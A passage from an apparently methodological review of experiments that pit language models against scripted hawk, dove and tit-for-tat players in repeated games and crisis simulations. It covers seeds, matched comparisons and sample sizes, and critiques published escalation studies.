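The engine's seed does not control the language model's own randomness. This randomness arises as the model repeatedly chooses the next token, a word or part of a word, from a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token. Researchers who run a model themselves can fix a second seed for these choices. Wang calls this brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. The second seed also cannot match a model to a script, since a script does not choose tokens.

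Even at temperature zero, a model on a company's servers can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) says this is only part of the explanation. Servers also process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change how they do the calculation, so the same prompt may get a different answer when the server is busier. A post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which Willison (2025) quotes, identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all hosted models are unpredictable in this way. Providers may also replace the model behind a name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out.

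The numerical differences are usually small. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several processors, batch sizes and models. They hardly affected tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. The differences are therefore unlikely to explain why one model does better than another on a benchmark. They matter more for a single game in which the model is nearly undecided between holding and escalating.

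A silent model update is a bigger risk to a matched comparison. If the researcher runs all the model's games in March and all the dove's games in May, the effect of an April update to the opponent will look like a difference between the model and the dove. Running the games in random order over the same period spreads the effect of such updates across both players. In one of their matched studies, Zhang and colleagues randomised the order of both the scenarios and the players.

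The seed also does not keep the two games alike once the players make different moves. If on turn 3 the model threatens a strike in one game and the dove concedes in the other, the opponent responds to different histories from turn 4 onwards. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that shared seeds do not imply shared trajectories in DECE. The difference between the final results still fairly measures the effect of changing the player. But if the opponent escalates on turn 6 of only one game, that move may be a response to what happened on turn 3, so comparing what the two players do next is weak evidence of how they would act in the same position.

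### Tying random events to turns

Many simulations take all their random numbers from one running list. The seed fixes the list, and each random event uses the next number on it. Once one game uses a number that the other does not, later events in the two games no longer get the same numbers, even though the seed is the same.

Take an engine in which a border incident occurs on any turn when the random number is below 0.20. The engine also draws a number to check for an accident, but only after a nuclear-level move, since only those moves can go wrong in this way. The list begins 0.62, 0.47, 0.12, 0.81. The model makes a nuclear threat on turn 1 and conventional moves after that, while the dove never makes a nuclear-level move:

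| | Turn 1, accident | Turn 1, border | Turn 2, border | Turn 3, border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | No draw | 0.62 | 0.47 | **0.12 (incident)** |
| **Model** | 0.62 | 0.47 | **0.12 (incident)** | 0.81 |

The threat did not cause an accident, but the border incident still moved from turn 3 to turn 2, even though nothing in the story of the crisis connects it to the threat. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same fault in disease models, where vaccinating one person can change whether an unrelated person falls ill, only because the program skips a random draw. Klein and colleagues note that in practice two runs with the same seed quickly become uncorrelated after they first differ.

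Buffalo and colleagues propose calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "turn 3, border incident". The border incident on turn 3 then gets the same number in both games, however many draws came before it. Klein and colleagues achieve a similar result by giving each type of decision its own list of random numbers and moving to a fixed place in that list at each time step. In some of their disease models, this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by more than a factor of ten. A crisis simulation with language models would probably gain less, because the models' own randomness remains.

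The experimenter has to decide which events share a random number. Suppose that on turn 5 the model makes a nuclear threat with a 5% chance of an accident, while the hawk launches a strike with a 15% chance. If the number is labelled "turn 5, state A, accident", both moves use the same one. A draw of 0.08 then causes an accident for the hawk but not for the model, and no draw can cause one for the model alone. If the label also includes the type of move, the two moves get separate numbers, and the model may have an accident when the hawk does not. Buffalo and colleagues stress that this choice is an assumption about the world being modelled and that no program can make it automatically. For comparing players, a shared number seems better because the riskier move never benefits from better luck.

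They also suggest testing the matching by adding a random draw that has no effect on the game and rerunning the same seed with scripted players. If anything changes, the events are not properly matched, but an unchanged result does not prove that they are.

Simulations that use one running list of random numbers still give the correct average for each player over many seeds. However, they lose the extra precision from pairing, and a researcher can no longer claim that only the player differed between two paired games.

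### How many games, and what counts as one

Because a language model may play the same scenario differently each time, a researcher can either add scenarios and seeds or repeat the ones already in use. Wang separates the variation between questions from the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, apply a similar formula to games, with shared opponents in place of questions. For M matched scenarios, each with its own seed and K repeats per player, the standard error of the difference is

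√((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / M)

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference across scenarios, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each player's results when the same scenario is repeated. A true difference must be at least about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the conventional 5% significance level.

In the earlier example, the variance of a paired difference was 320. Suppose that 100 of this comes from differences between scenarios and 220 from repeats:

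| Design | Games per player | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 scenarios, 1 repeat | 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| 30 scenarios, 5 repeats | 150 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 150 scenarios, 1 repeat | 150 | 1.5 | 4.1 |

With 150 games to run, new scenarios are better than repeats if they are equally easy to produce. Repeats make sense when someone has to write each scenario by hand, and they are the only way to see how much a model varies in an identical situation. Games between two deterministic scripts need no repeats because the same seed always gives the same game, but games between a script and a language model do, even when the script is a dove.

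Pairing and repetition together can make much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per question can detect a gap between two models only if it is at least about 11 percentage points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

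Games may need more repetition than question-and-answer tests. Mammadli and colleagues ran ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, against each other in five one-round games, playing each pairing 300 times. The number of runs needed to rank 95% of the pairs of models in the same order as all 300 runs did ranged from 20 in a game about setting production levels to 200 in one about dividing troops between battlefields, where the models all played much alike. The share of differences large enough to detect stopped rising at around 150 runs. They call each run a seed, but the runs are independent repetitions, not matched games.

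In Chicken, one of the five games, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 chose the aggressive move in 96% of rounds. The 3-billion and 30-billion versions never chose it, so two models in the family behaved like the dove and one was close to the hawk. These are small models in one-round games, so the results don't show how many runs a ten-turn crisis needs. Still, Payne's whole tournament had 21 games, which seems few by comparison.

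A long game does not make up for a small number of games. Thirty games of ten turns contain 300 moves, but a model that escalates on turn 2 may stay at that level until the end, so its last eight moves add almost no information. Treating all 300 moves as independent could make the standard error about three times too small. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole scenarios. They draw at random from the scenarios they ran, allowing repeats, and include every game from each scenario drawn. They then recalculate the difference. They repeat this many thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the range of uncertainty.

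### Replies that the engine cannot use

A script always returns a legal move, but a language model may return an illegal one or text that the engine cannot read. The researcher then has to decide what happens in the game and how to count the reply.

If a model returns an unreadable reply, asking again gives it a second chance that a scripted policy never needs. Substituting a peaceful move makes an unreliable model look more dovish than it is, while counting the reply as defection, as at least one study does, makes it look more hawkish. Suppose a model always tries to cooperate but returns an unreadable reply 5% of the time. If those replies count as defection, about 40% of its ten-turn games will contain at least one recorded attack, and a tit-for-tat opponent will retaliate for each one. Dropping the affected games also biases the comparison if the model tends to fail in tense situations,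 because the remaining games are unusually calm.

Studies should report the rate of unusable replies beside the main result, whatever rule they use to handle them. It also helps to score the games twice, counting every unusable reply first as the most peaceful legal move and then as the most aggressive. Changing a move mid-game means replaying the rest of the game. If the conclusion changes, the study has mostly measured how well the models format their replies. Zhang and colleagues disabled both retries and substitute moves in the seven games they added to their original three.

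### DECE: random, rule-based and tree-search players

DECE comes close to a matched comparison of scripts, but it uses board games such as Splendor, Azul and 7 Wonders, in which players compete for points and cannot start a war. The main study ranks twelve players, each a language model with a particular harness, the software that supplies its tools and manages its memory. They played 480 three-player matches, and each took every seat equally often. The main score is the share of opponents that a player outranks, with ties counting as half.

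Zhang and colleagues also tested three players without a language model:

- Random picks any legal move.
- Heuristic scores each move by fixed rules for that game and usually takes the highest, but explores at random with a probability of 10%.
- The tree-search player uses the game engine to simulate up to 1,024 possible continuations before each move.

Random, Heuristic and tree search each played 60 matches, six per game, against two language-model opponents at a time. The seeds, seats and opponents were identical for all three. On average, Random outranked 0.8% of its opponents, Heuristic 10.0% and tree search 44.6%.

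Random and tree search played the same matches, so the gap of almost 44 points between them comes from changing the player, apart from the opponents' own randomness. The ranked models, however, played different matches, with different seeds and combinations of opponents. Their averages ran from 16.0% to 75.6%, which places tree search only roughly, somewhere in the middle. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, scored 42.9%, with a 95% interval of 35.3% to 50.3%, so these results cannot show whether it is better or worse than tree search. To find out, Zhang and colleagues would have to run the model in the same 60 matches in place of the script.

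Results also varied widely between games, which the average does not show. Tree search outranked 83% of its opponents in Brass: Birmingham and none in Wingspan, though each figure comes from only six matches. Heuristic outranked 50% in Splendor and no more than 17% in any other game. A calculating script can evidently be strong in one game and very weak in another, even when the same people write it.

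In two further studies, Zhang and colleagues kept the model and changed only its harness, with the seed, seat and opponents fixed. In Splendor, Qwen3.8-Max outranked 33.3% of its opponents with the OpenCode harness and 91.7% with Qwen Code. It did better with Qwen Code in all six scenarios. If the harness made no difference, six out of six in either direction would have a probability of about 3%, and correcting for the four comparisons in that study raises this to 12.5%. This is the strongest evidence the test can give with six pairs, however large the improvement. The result is still a reason for caution in crisis simulations, where a change of memory or tools between two sets of games could look like a difference between models.

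### LudoBench: the same positions for everyone

Another way to stop games from drifting apart is to give every player the same set of separate positions instead of a whole game, so that earlier moves can't affect the comparison. Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, wrote 480 positions for Ludo, a race game in which players roll a die and move one of four pieces. Each position presents a particular choice, such as capturing an opponent's piece or bringing one's own piece home. Six language models chose a move in every position, and Jain and Kumar compared their choices with those of a scripted game-theory player, which looks two moves ahead, averages over the possible rolls and assumes that its opponents reply well.

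Each of the six models chose the same move as the script in 40% to 46% of positions. Jain and Kumar conclude that more than half of the models' moves were worse than they could have been, but this assumes that the script's moves were the best available. The script won only 59% of 200 games against a much simpler rule that looks one step ahead, so some of its choices may be no better than the alternatives. The models' rate of agreement may not be much better than chance either, since a player that picks at random would match the script half the time when there are two legal moves and a quarter of the time when there are four.

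DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku had similar average agreement with the script, but they played in opposite styles. When a model could either capture a piece or bring one home, the script always brought the piece home. DeepSeek-Chat never agreed with it there, and Haiku agreed 88% of the time. When the choice was between bringing a new piece into play and advancing one already in play, DeepSeek-Chat agreed 88% of the time and Haiku 5%. In a crisis simulation, two models could likewise have the same overall agreement with tit-for-tat even if one attacks too soon and the other fails to retaliate.

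Illegal moves complicate the comparison further. Jain and Kumar did not list the legal moves in the prompt, so the models had to work them out from the rules, whereas the script already had them. Qwen-2.5-7B chose an illegal move 39% of the time, compared with less than 1% for DeepSeek-Chat and Haiku. The program recorded each illegal reply, replaced it with a random legal move and left it out of the rates for behaviour such as capturing. Illegal replies still lowered the agreement scores, however, so Qwen-2.5-7B's 46% agreement reflects both its grasp of the rules and its strategy. All six models are small or old by late 2026, and Jain and Kumar give no confidence intervals.

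In one part of LudoBench, Jain and Kumar showed each model the same board twice and changed only the story that came with it. One story was neutral, and the other described an opponent who had recently captured one of the model's pieces. Qwen-Plus changed its move between versions in 33% of cases and DeepSeek-Chat in 20%, while the other four models did so in at most 6%. The game-theory player never changed its move, since it uses only the board. Jain and Kumar set the temperature to zero and attribute the changes to the story, but hosted models can vary even at that setting. Giving each model the neutral version twice would show how often its move changes when the story stays the same.

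## Experiments in which language models play against scripts

Most experiments that put language models and scripts in the same game use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The scripts usually play against the model rather than in its place, and the players earn points instead of fighting over territory, so the results are only indirect evidence about crises. They do show how models treat a hawk, a dove or tit-for-tat, which simulations with only language models cannot.

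### What a fixed opponent tests

A script never changes its rule, so a researcher can work out the best possible reply to it and see how far the model falls short. For a ten-round match with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Opponent | Best reply | Best score | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | Defect every round | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| **Hawk** | Defect every round | 10 | 0 | 10 |
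| **Tit-for-tat** | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 30 | 14 |

The dove tests whether a model exploits a player who never retaliates, and the hawk tests whether it protects itself. Tit-for-tat tests whether it can maintain cooperation and restore it after a defection. A model that always defects gets the best possible score against the dove and the hawk without responding to their moves, so only tit-for-tat reveals this weakness.

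With some fixed opponents, it is hard to tell why a model defects. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play an agent that defects once and cooperates in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, and they call the model rather unforgiving. But after its one defection this opponent is a dove, so defecting forever also scores the most points, and the experiment can't distinguish a grudge from exploitation. Using an opponent that defects once and then plays tit-for-tat would distinguish them, because a grudge against that player loses points.

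Random opponents have a similar drawback. They don't react to the model's moves, so defection scores best however often they cooperate, and a model that reciprocates their cooperation lowers its own score. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) varied how often a random player cooperated and recorded how Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 responded. The models rarely defected first, and they were highly uncooperative when the opponent seldom cooperated.

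### Seven tournaments with ten scripts

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran the fullest comparison of models and scripts in one population. They wrote ten scripts, including tit-for-tat, a generous and a suspicious version of it, grim trigger, Pavlov, a random player and a Bayesian calculating policy, but no hawk or dove. In six of the seven tournaments, two copies of each script joined two copies each of an OpenAI and a Google model, which made 24 players. Each tournament had five phases, and every player met every other once per phase, which made 276 matches per phase.

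After each round, the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament, and the prompt included this probability. Matches lasted about 10, 4 or 1.3 rounds on average. Cooperating with tit-for-tat is worthwhile only if the match has more than a two-thirds chance of continuing, which was true in the first two settings but not in the third.

Between phases, successful players multiplied:

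new number of copies = old number × (player's average score per move / mean of these averages across all types of player)²

The program rounded the result to a whole number and then adjusted the population back to its original size. These are the numbers of copies in the last phase:

| Tournament | Google | OpenAI | Bayesian | Tit-for-tat | Most numerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older models, 10%** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Pavlov (6) |
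| **Older models, 25%** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| **Newer models, 10%** | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | Bayesian (7) |
| **Newer models, 25%** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | All equal |
| **Newer models, 75%** | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Google (16) |
| **Newer models, 10%, a random player added each phase** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Bayesian and generous tit-for-tat (4) |

The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The seventh tournament, also at 10%, started with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian script and the random player. It ended with six copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, six of the Bayesian script, five of Claude 3 Haiku and three of GPT-4o mini.

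The Bayesian script did well when matches were long. In all four tournaments where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each move, it gained copies, and no language model finished with more copies than it did. The script considers only four types of opponent (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, hawk and dove), but that was apparently enough against a population made up mostly of reciprocating scripts. At 75%, it died out because three in four matches ended after the first move, leaving it almost no chance to learn.

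Every script that opens with cooperation died out. The only survivors were Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection. Gemini cooperated in just 2.2% of its moves, and a hawk would probably have done as well. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had died out by the third phase. Gemini's adjustment to match length was more impressive than its victory, since it cooperated 85% of the time when matches were long. Still, a very short script could do much the same by playing grim trigger when the stated chance of ending is one third or less and defecting when it is higher.

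Survival is a coarse measure because, with rounding, a player with two copies has to score about 12% above the mean to gain a third and about 13% below it to lose one. In the 25% setting, no player crossed those thresholds, so the population of newer models and scripts never changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros therefore describe this setting as an equilibrium "sweet spot", but the scores per move did differ, with Gemini fourth and GPT-4o mini eighth of the twelve types of player.

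### How the models responded to the previous round

A more detailed measure is how often a player cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. The first two rows below come from the 10% tournament with the newer models and the next four from the seventh tournament. The last two give what the rules of tit-for-tat and grim trigger imply. All figures are percentages:

| Player | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
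|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.9 or less |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash (seventh)** | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| **GPT-4o mini (seventh)** | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku (seventh)** | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |
| **Bayesian (seventh)** | 99.6 | 3.6 | 48.0 | 3.5 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
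| **Grim trigger** | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After mutual defection in the 10% tournament, Gemini cooperated 8.3% of the time and GPT-4o mini 8.9%, so neither model often tried to end a run of mutual defection. The column for rounds in which only the player defected separates tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after the opponent cooperates, while grim trigger, once provoked, does not. Gemini and GPT-4o mini were both closer to grim trigger on this measure, and Claude 3 Haiku was closer to tit-for-tat. When only the opponent had defected, Claude still cooperated 62.6% of the time, whereas both scripts always defect.

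Payne and Alloui-Cros call these profiles strategic fingerprints, but they depend on the opponents as well as the model. GPT-4o mini cooperated after 15.5% of one-sided defections by its opponent in one tournament and 47.3% in the other. The model and the chance of ending were the same in both, but language models made up more than half of the starting population in the second. This percentage also falls both when a model exploits a peaceful player and when it keeps defecting against a random one, which is good play.

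Each tournament ran only once, which is a serious weakness because a strategy that does well by luck in one phase has more copies in the next. Reruns of Axelrod's second tournament showed how often a different random seed can change the winner. All the models are old by late 2026. The prompt also told them to maximise their total score, so the results don't show how they would behave with a different goal or none. Both companies' models received identical wording, which makes the comparison fairer, but a different layout might have changed the results, as Ye and colleagues found with GPT-5.2.

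### Newer models against hawks, doves and tit-for-tat

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they faced 13 scripts, among them a hawk, a dove and tit-for-tat, but no Bayesian policy. The table gives the percentage of moves on which a player cooperated, depending on what its opponent had just done. Affonso pools ten games about cooperation, four of them versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

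| Player | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 100 | 0 |
| **Dove** | 100 | 100 |
| **Hawk** | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 Nano is close to the hawk, and Claude Opus 4.6 is close to tit-for-tat. Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger because they almost never cooperate right after a defection, but tit-for-tat never does either. To tell the two scripts apart, one also needs to know the player's own previous move, which these two percentages don't include.

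Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the models didn't face the same mix of opponents. The nine most expensive models met only scripts, playing each script once in each game. The 16 cheaper models also played each other, so they faced many more opponents that defect. First-round moves avoid this problem because neither player has seen the other move yet. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 100% of first rounds and GPT-5 Nano in 2.4%, so most of the gap probably comes from the models themselves.

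Anthropic's leading models also cooperated with the dove in every round, scoring 30 points over ten rounds when they could have scored 50. They were less consistent at the end of a match, but across all opponents Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in round nine to zero in round ten. A calculating policy would make the same last-round switch against tit-for-tat. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not reason backwards from the end of the game.

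A much smaller model exploited the dove readily and had more trouble making peace. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) ran a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 against a dove, a hawk, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player, with 50 games of 30 rounds against each. They showed the model the last ten rounds, told it there was a 70% chance that the game would continue, and asked it for the action that best served its long-run interest.

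Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted the model's written reasoning at several points with two multiple-choice questions, one about the type of opponent and one about the next move, and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. By the last ten rounds against the dove, its average probability of defecting was 98%. Against the hawk, its average probability of defecting at the end of its reasoning was 94% over the whole game. Against tit-for-tat, the probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten, although cooperation was the best reply.

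The model often mistook tit-for-tat for a hawk. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the two look exactly alike in the record that the prompt shows. A calculating policy could find out which it faces by cooperating twice in a row. If each round counts for 70% of the one before, this costs 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 points against a hawk. Against tit-for-tat, it restores peace and raises the expected total from 3.3 points to 7. The offer is therefore worth making if the chance that the opponent is tit-for-tat is at least

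1.7 / (1.7 + 3.7) ≈ 0.32

In the last ten rounds, the model put the probability that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat at 43% on average. This average is misleading because the games had split into two groups, one in which the model identified tit-for-tat and another in which it thought tit-for-tat unlikely. In the second group, the model had no reason to test its belief, so the fighting continued and seemed to confirm that the opponent was a hawk.

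### Strategies that models write as code

A model can also write its whole strategy before the game. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models wrote them in ordinary language, and GPT-4o turned them into Python programs. The study produced 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and prompt style. Each program was a script that a researcher could read and run against the classic ones.

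The aggressive strategies cooperated more than hawks would. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% to 30% of their moves, and two of them averaged 1.81 points a round against each other, where two hawks would get 1. Most of the cooperative strategies opened peacefully and then followed something like tit-for-tat rather than playing dove, and they cooperated only 37% of the time against aggressive opponents. Willis and colleagues entered the strategies in a tournament with 11 classic scripts and repeated it with 200 seeds. The cooperative and neutral strategies did well and the aggressive ones did poorly, although GPT-4o's aggressive strategies improved markedly after the model criticised and rewrote them.

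In other matches, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. Two doves would then average 2.89 points a round, and two tit-for-tat players 2.25. With the basic prompt, pairs of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62, so they recovered from accidents better than tit-for-tat does. Claude's averaged 2.07, worse than tit-for-tat, even though they had scored 2.99 without accidents. Running the programs made this weakness obvious, though reading them might also have revealed it.

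This method avoids several problems of matched comparisons. A provider can't update the program halfway through a study, and the program never returns an unreadable reply and can play thousands of games on the same seeds at almost no cost. The method also separates the strategy from the model's ability to read a long list of moves, a task that Willis and colleagues regard as a weakness of language models in move-by-move play.

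The drawback is that the model must commit to a strategy before it meets any opponent. The program can adapt only in ways the model planned beforehand, and it can't interpret an unexpected message. Translation into code can also introduce errors. Willis and colleagues repaired faulty programs by hand when the intention was clear and replaced the others. Most importantly, a model may not follow its own written plan when it chooses one move at a time. Comparing the model's normal play with the program's would test this directly.

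In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. This time each model coded its own strategies for three games about contributing to a common good or sharing a resource, producing 9,216 strategies in all. Half the prompts were for strategies that put the group first, and half were for selfish ones.

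Players had only two moves and saw only how many others had cooperated, so every strategy could be run on all 5,461 opponent histories in a seven-round game with four players. The classic scripts were reference points on a map of the results, not opponents. In the public goods game, Gemini's group-minded strategies were closest to a script that cooperates only if all three other players have just done so. Claude's and GPT's were closer to one that cooperates if at least one other player has just done so. All three models were given the same request to put the group first, so the difference lies in how they turned it into a rule.

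An escalation ladder would make such a complete check much harder. Even with one opponent, eleven rungs and seven turns give about 1.9 million histories, and ten turns give about 2.6 billion, so a researcher would have to sample them.

### Reasoning about the opponent or recognising the game

The models were certainly trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat, so good play might come from recalling the standard advice. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reason instead. They had the models explain each of their 31,949 moves, and about three quarters of the explanations in a 10% sample discussed the opponent. They also point out that different models played differently although they had presumably been trained on the same literature, and that random match lengths and language-model opponents created situations no text describes.

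These observations are compatible with recall. A player can use tit-for-tat or grim trigger against an unfamiliar opponent, in a game with an uncertain ending, without any theory of who that opponent is. Two models could recall different rules, and the textbooks that teach these strategies also advise defecting when the game will probably end soon. In one explanation from the 75% tournament, Gemini recommended tit-for-tat because it was "highly effective in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios".

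In the same explanation, Gemini wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, when the right answer was 1.33, and it cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the written reasoning affects the move. That seems plausible, but a model that recalls a rule and wrongly calculates that the rule applies would also cooperate here.

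Researchers have tried to hide from models which game they are playing, with limited success. Tirapongprasert and colleagues left out the game's name but called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", and in one game the model raised the possibility that its opponent was using tit-for-tat. Affonso replaced the moves with random letters, yet the sample answers still mention cooperation, defection and dominant strategies. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves blue and yellow but keeps the familiar 3 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating alone. Willis and colleagues, in one version of their 2025 experiment, described situations such as a trade negotiation and avoided the language of game theory. The resulting strategies still looked game-theoretic to the researchers, but the models had seen the actual game before finalising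 them.

When the model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied played against tit-for-tat, its average probability of choosing the best move fell from 71% before it reasoned to 35% afterwards. Recognition alone doesn't explain this result, because a model that merely recalled the standard advice should have done well against such a famous script. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier. Against the dove, reasoning raised the probability of the best move from 27% to 83%.

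The timing also suggests that the model used its beliefs about the opponent to choose its moves. For all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in its intended move better than the reverse. However, the multiple-choice question listed the five types, so the researchers supplied the possible beliefs, and the results come from a single, fairly small model. On this evidence, the model probably recognised the kind of game and also tried to work out whom it was playing, though often badly.

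A sharper test would change the payoffs so that the usual advice, to keep cooperating with tit-for-tat, is wrong. If the reward for mutual cooperation drops from 3 to 2, the payoffs still have the order that defines a Prisoner's Dilemma. But in a long match against tit-for-tat, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating now earns 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 per round, while steady cooperation earns 2. A model that relies on the usual advice would keep cooperating, while one that works out the best reply to this opponent would start to alternate.

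## Crisis simulations played by language models

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) has the closest published design to a crisis simulation that uses scripts alongside language models. The researcher fixes both sides' moves for nine rounds, and a language model makes only the tenth. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) also mentions early work by Jon Wetzel and others that compares models with an optimal policy learned by trial and error.

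In the other simulations, every player is a language model. We can work out some of what a scripted hawk or dove would have done from the rules, but finding out the rest would require running new games.

### Eight nations over fourteen days

Most later studies refer back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight agents, all running on the same model, lead invented nations, some of which want to overturn the existing order. On each of 14 simulated days, each agent chooses up to three actions from a list of 27, which runs from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and can send any number of messages. GPT-3.5 then summarizes the consequences. Rivera and colleagues ran five models ten times each in three scenarios: a neutral one, one that begins with an invasion and one that begins with a cyberattack.

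Each nation's daily score was the sum of the points for its actions: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for a neutral action, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. No model's score fell significantly over the two weeks in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26, and it averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. Llama-2-Chat averaged 0.4. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not use nuclear weapons in any scenario.

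The score is hard to interpret because it also rises with the number of actions. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 took no violent action and averaged 9.8, while Llama-2-Chat, which used nuclear weapons, averaged 4.4. The published counts imply that GPT-4 submitted about three times as many actions. For comparison, a scripted dove that makes three conciliatory moves a day scores −6, a script that only postures each day scores 12 (more than GPT-4's average), and a scripted hawk that launches three nuclear strikes a day scores 180.

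All the models also built up their armies. Since the eight agents in a simulation were copies of the same model, this may be a tendency of the model or a reaction to seven other agents that were also arming. Replacing those seven with scripted doves would separate the two explanations. The models are long out of date, and the result that matters most today may be that about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

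### Payne's tournament, counted in games

Payne had each pair of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play six games, and each model play one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. One state has the better nuclear arsenal and the other has the bigger army. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement.

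Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. A lead of 5 points on the territory scale won any game at once. The table turns Payne's percentages back into games. Wins leave out the three games that models played against themselves:

| Model | Open-ended wins | Deadline wins | Reached tactical nuclear level | Reached strategic threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
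|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The headline figure of 95% is 20 games out of 21. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns and in which neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. If the games were independent draws from a larger population, this result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%.

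The label "tactical nuclear use" is also slightly too broad. It covers every move at 450 or above on the engine's hidden scale, including two rungs, at 850 and 950, that are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes. Payne reports only three cases of a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so at most three of the 20 games could have been counted because of a threat alone. The tally of all-out nuclear war also includes two cases in which GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung and the engine's accident rule raised the move to the top one. If the tactical tally works the same way, it includes any game in which a model only threatened a strike and an accident turned the threat into a real one. Payne's turn-by-turn records would show how often that happened.

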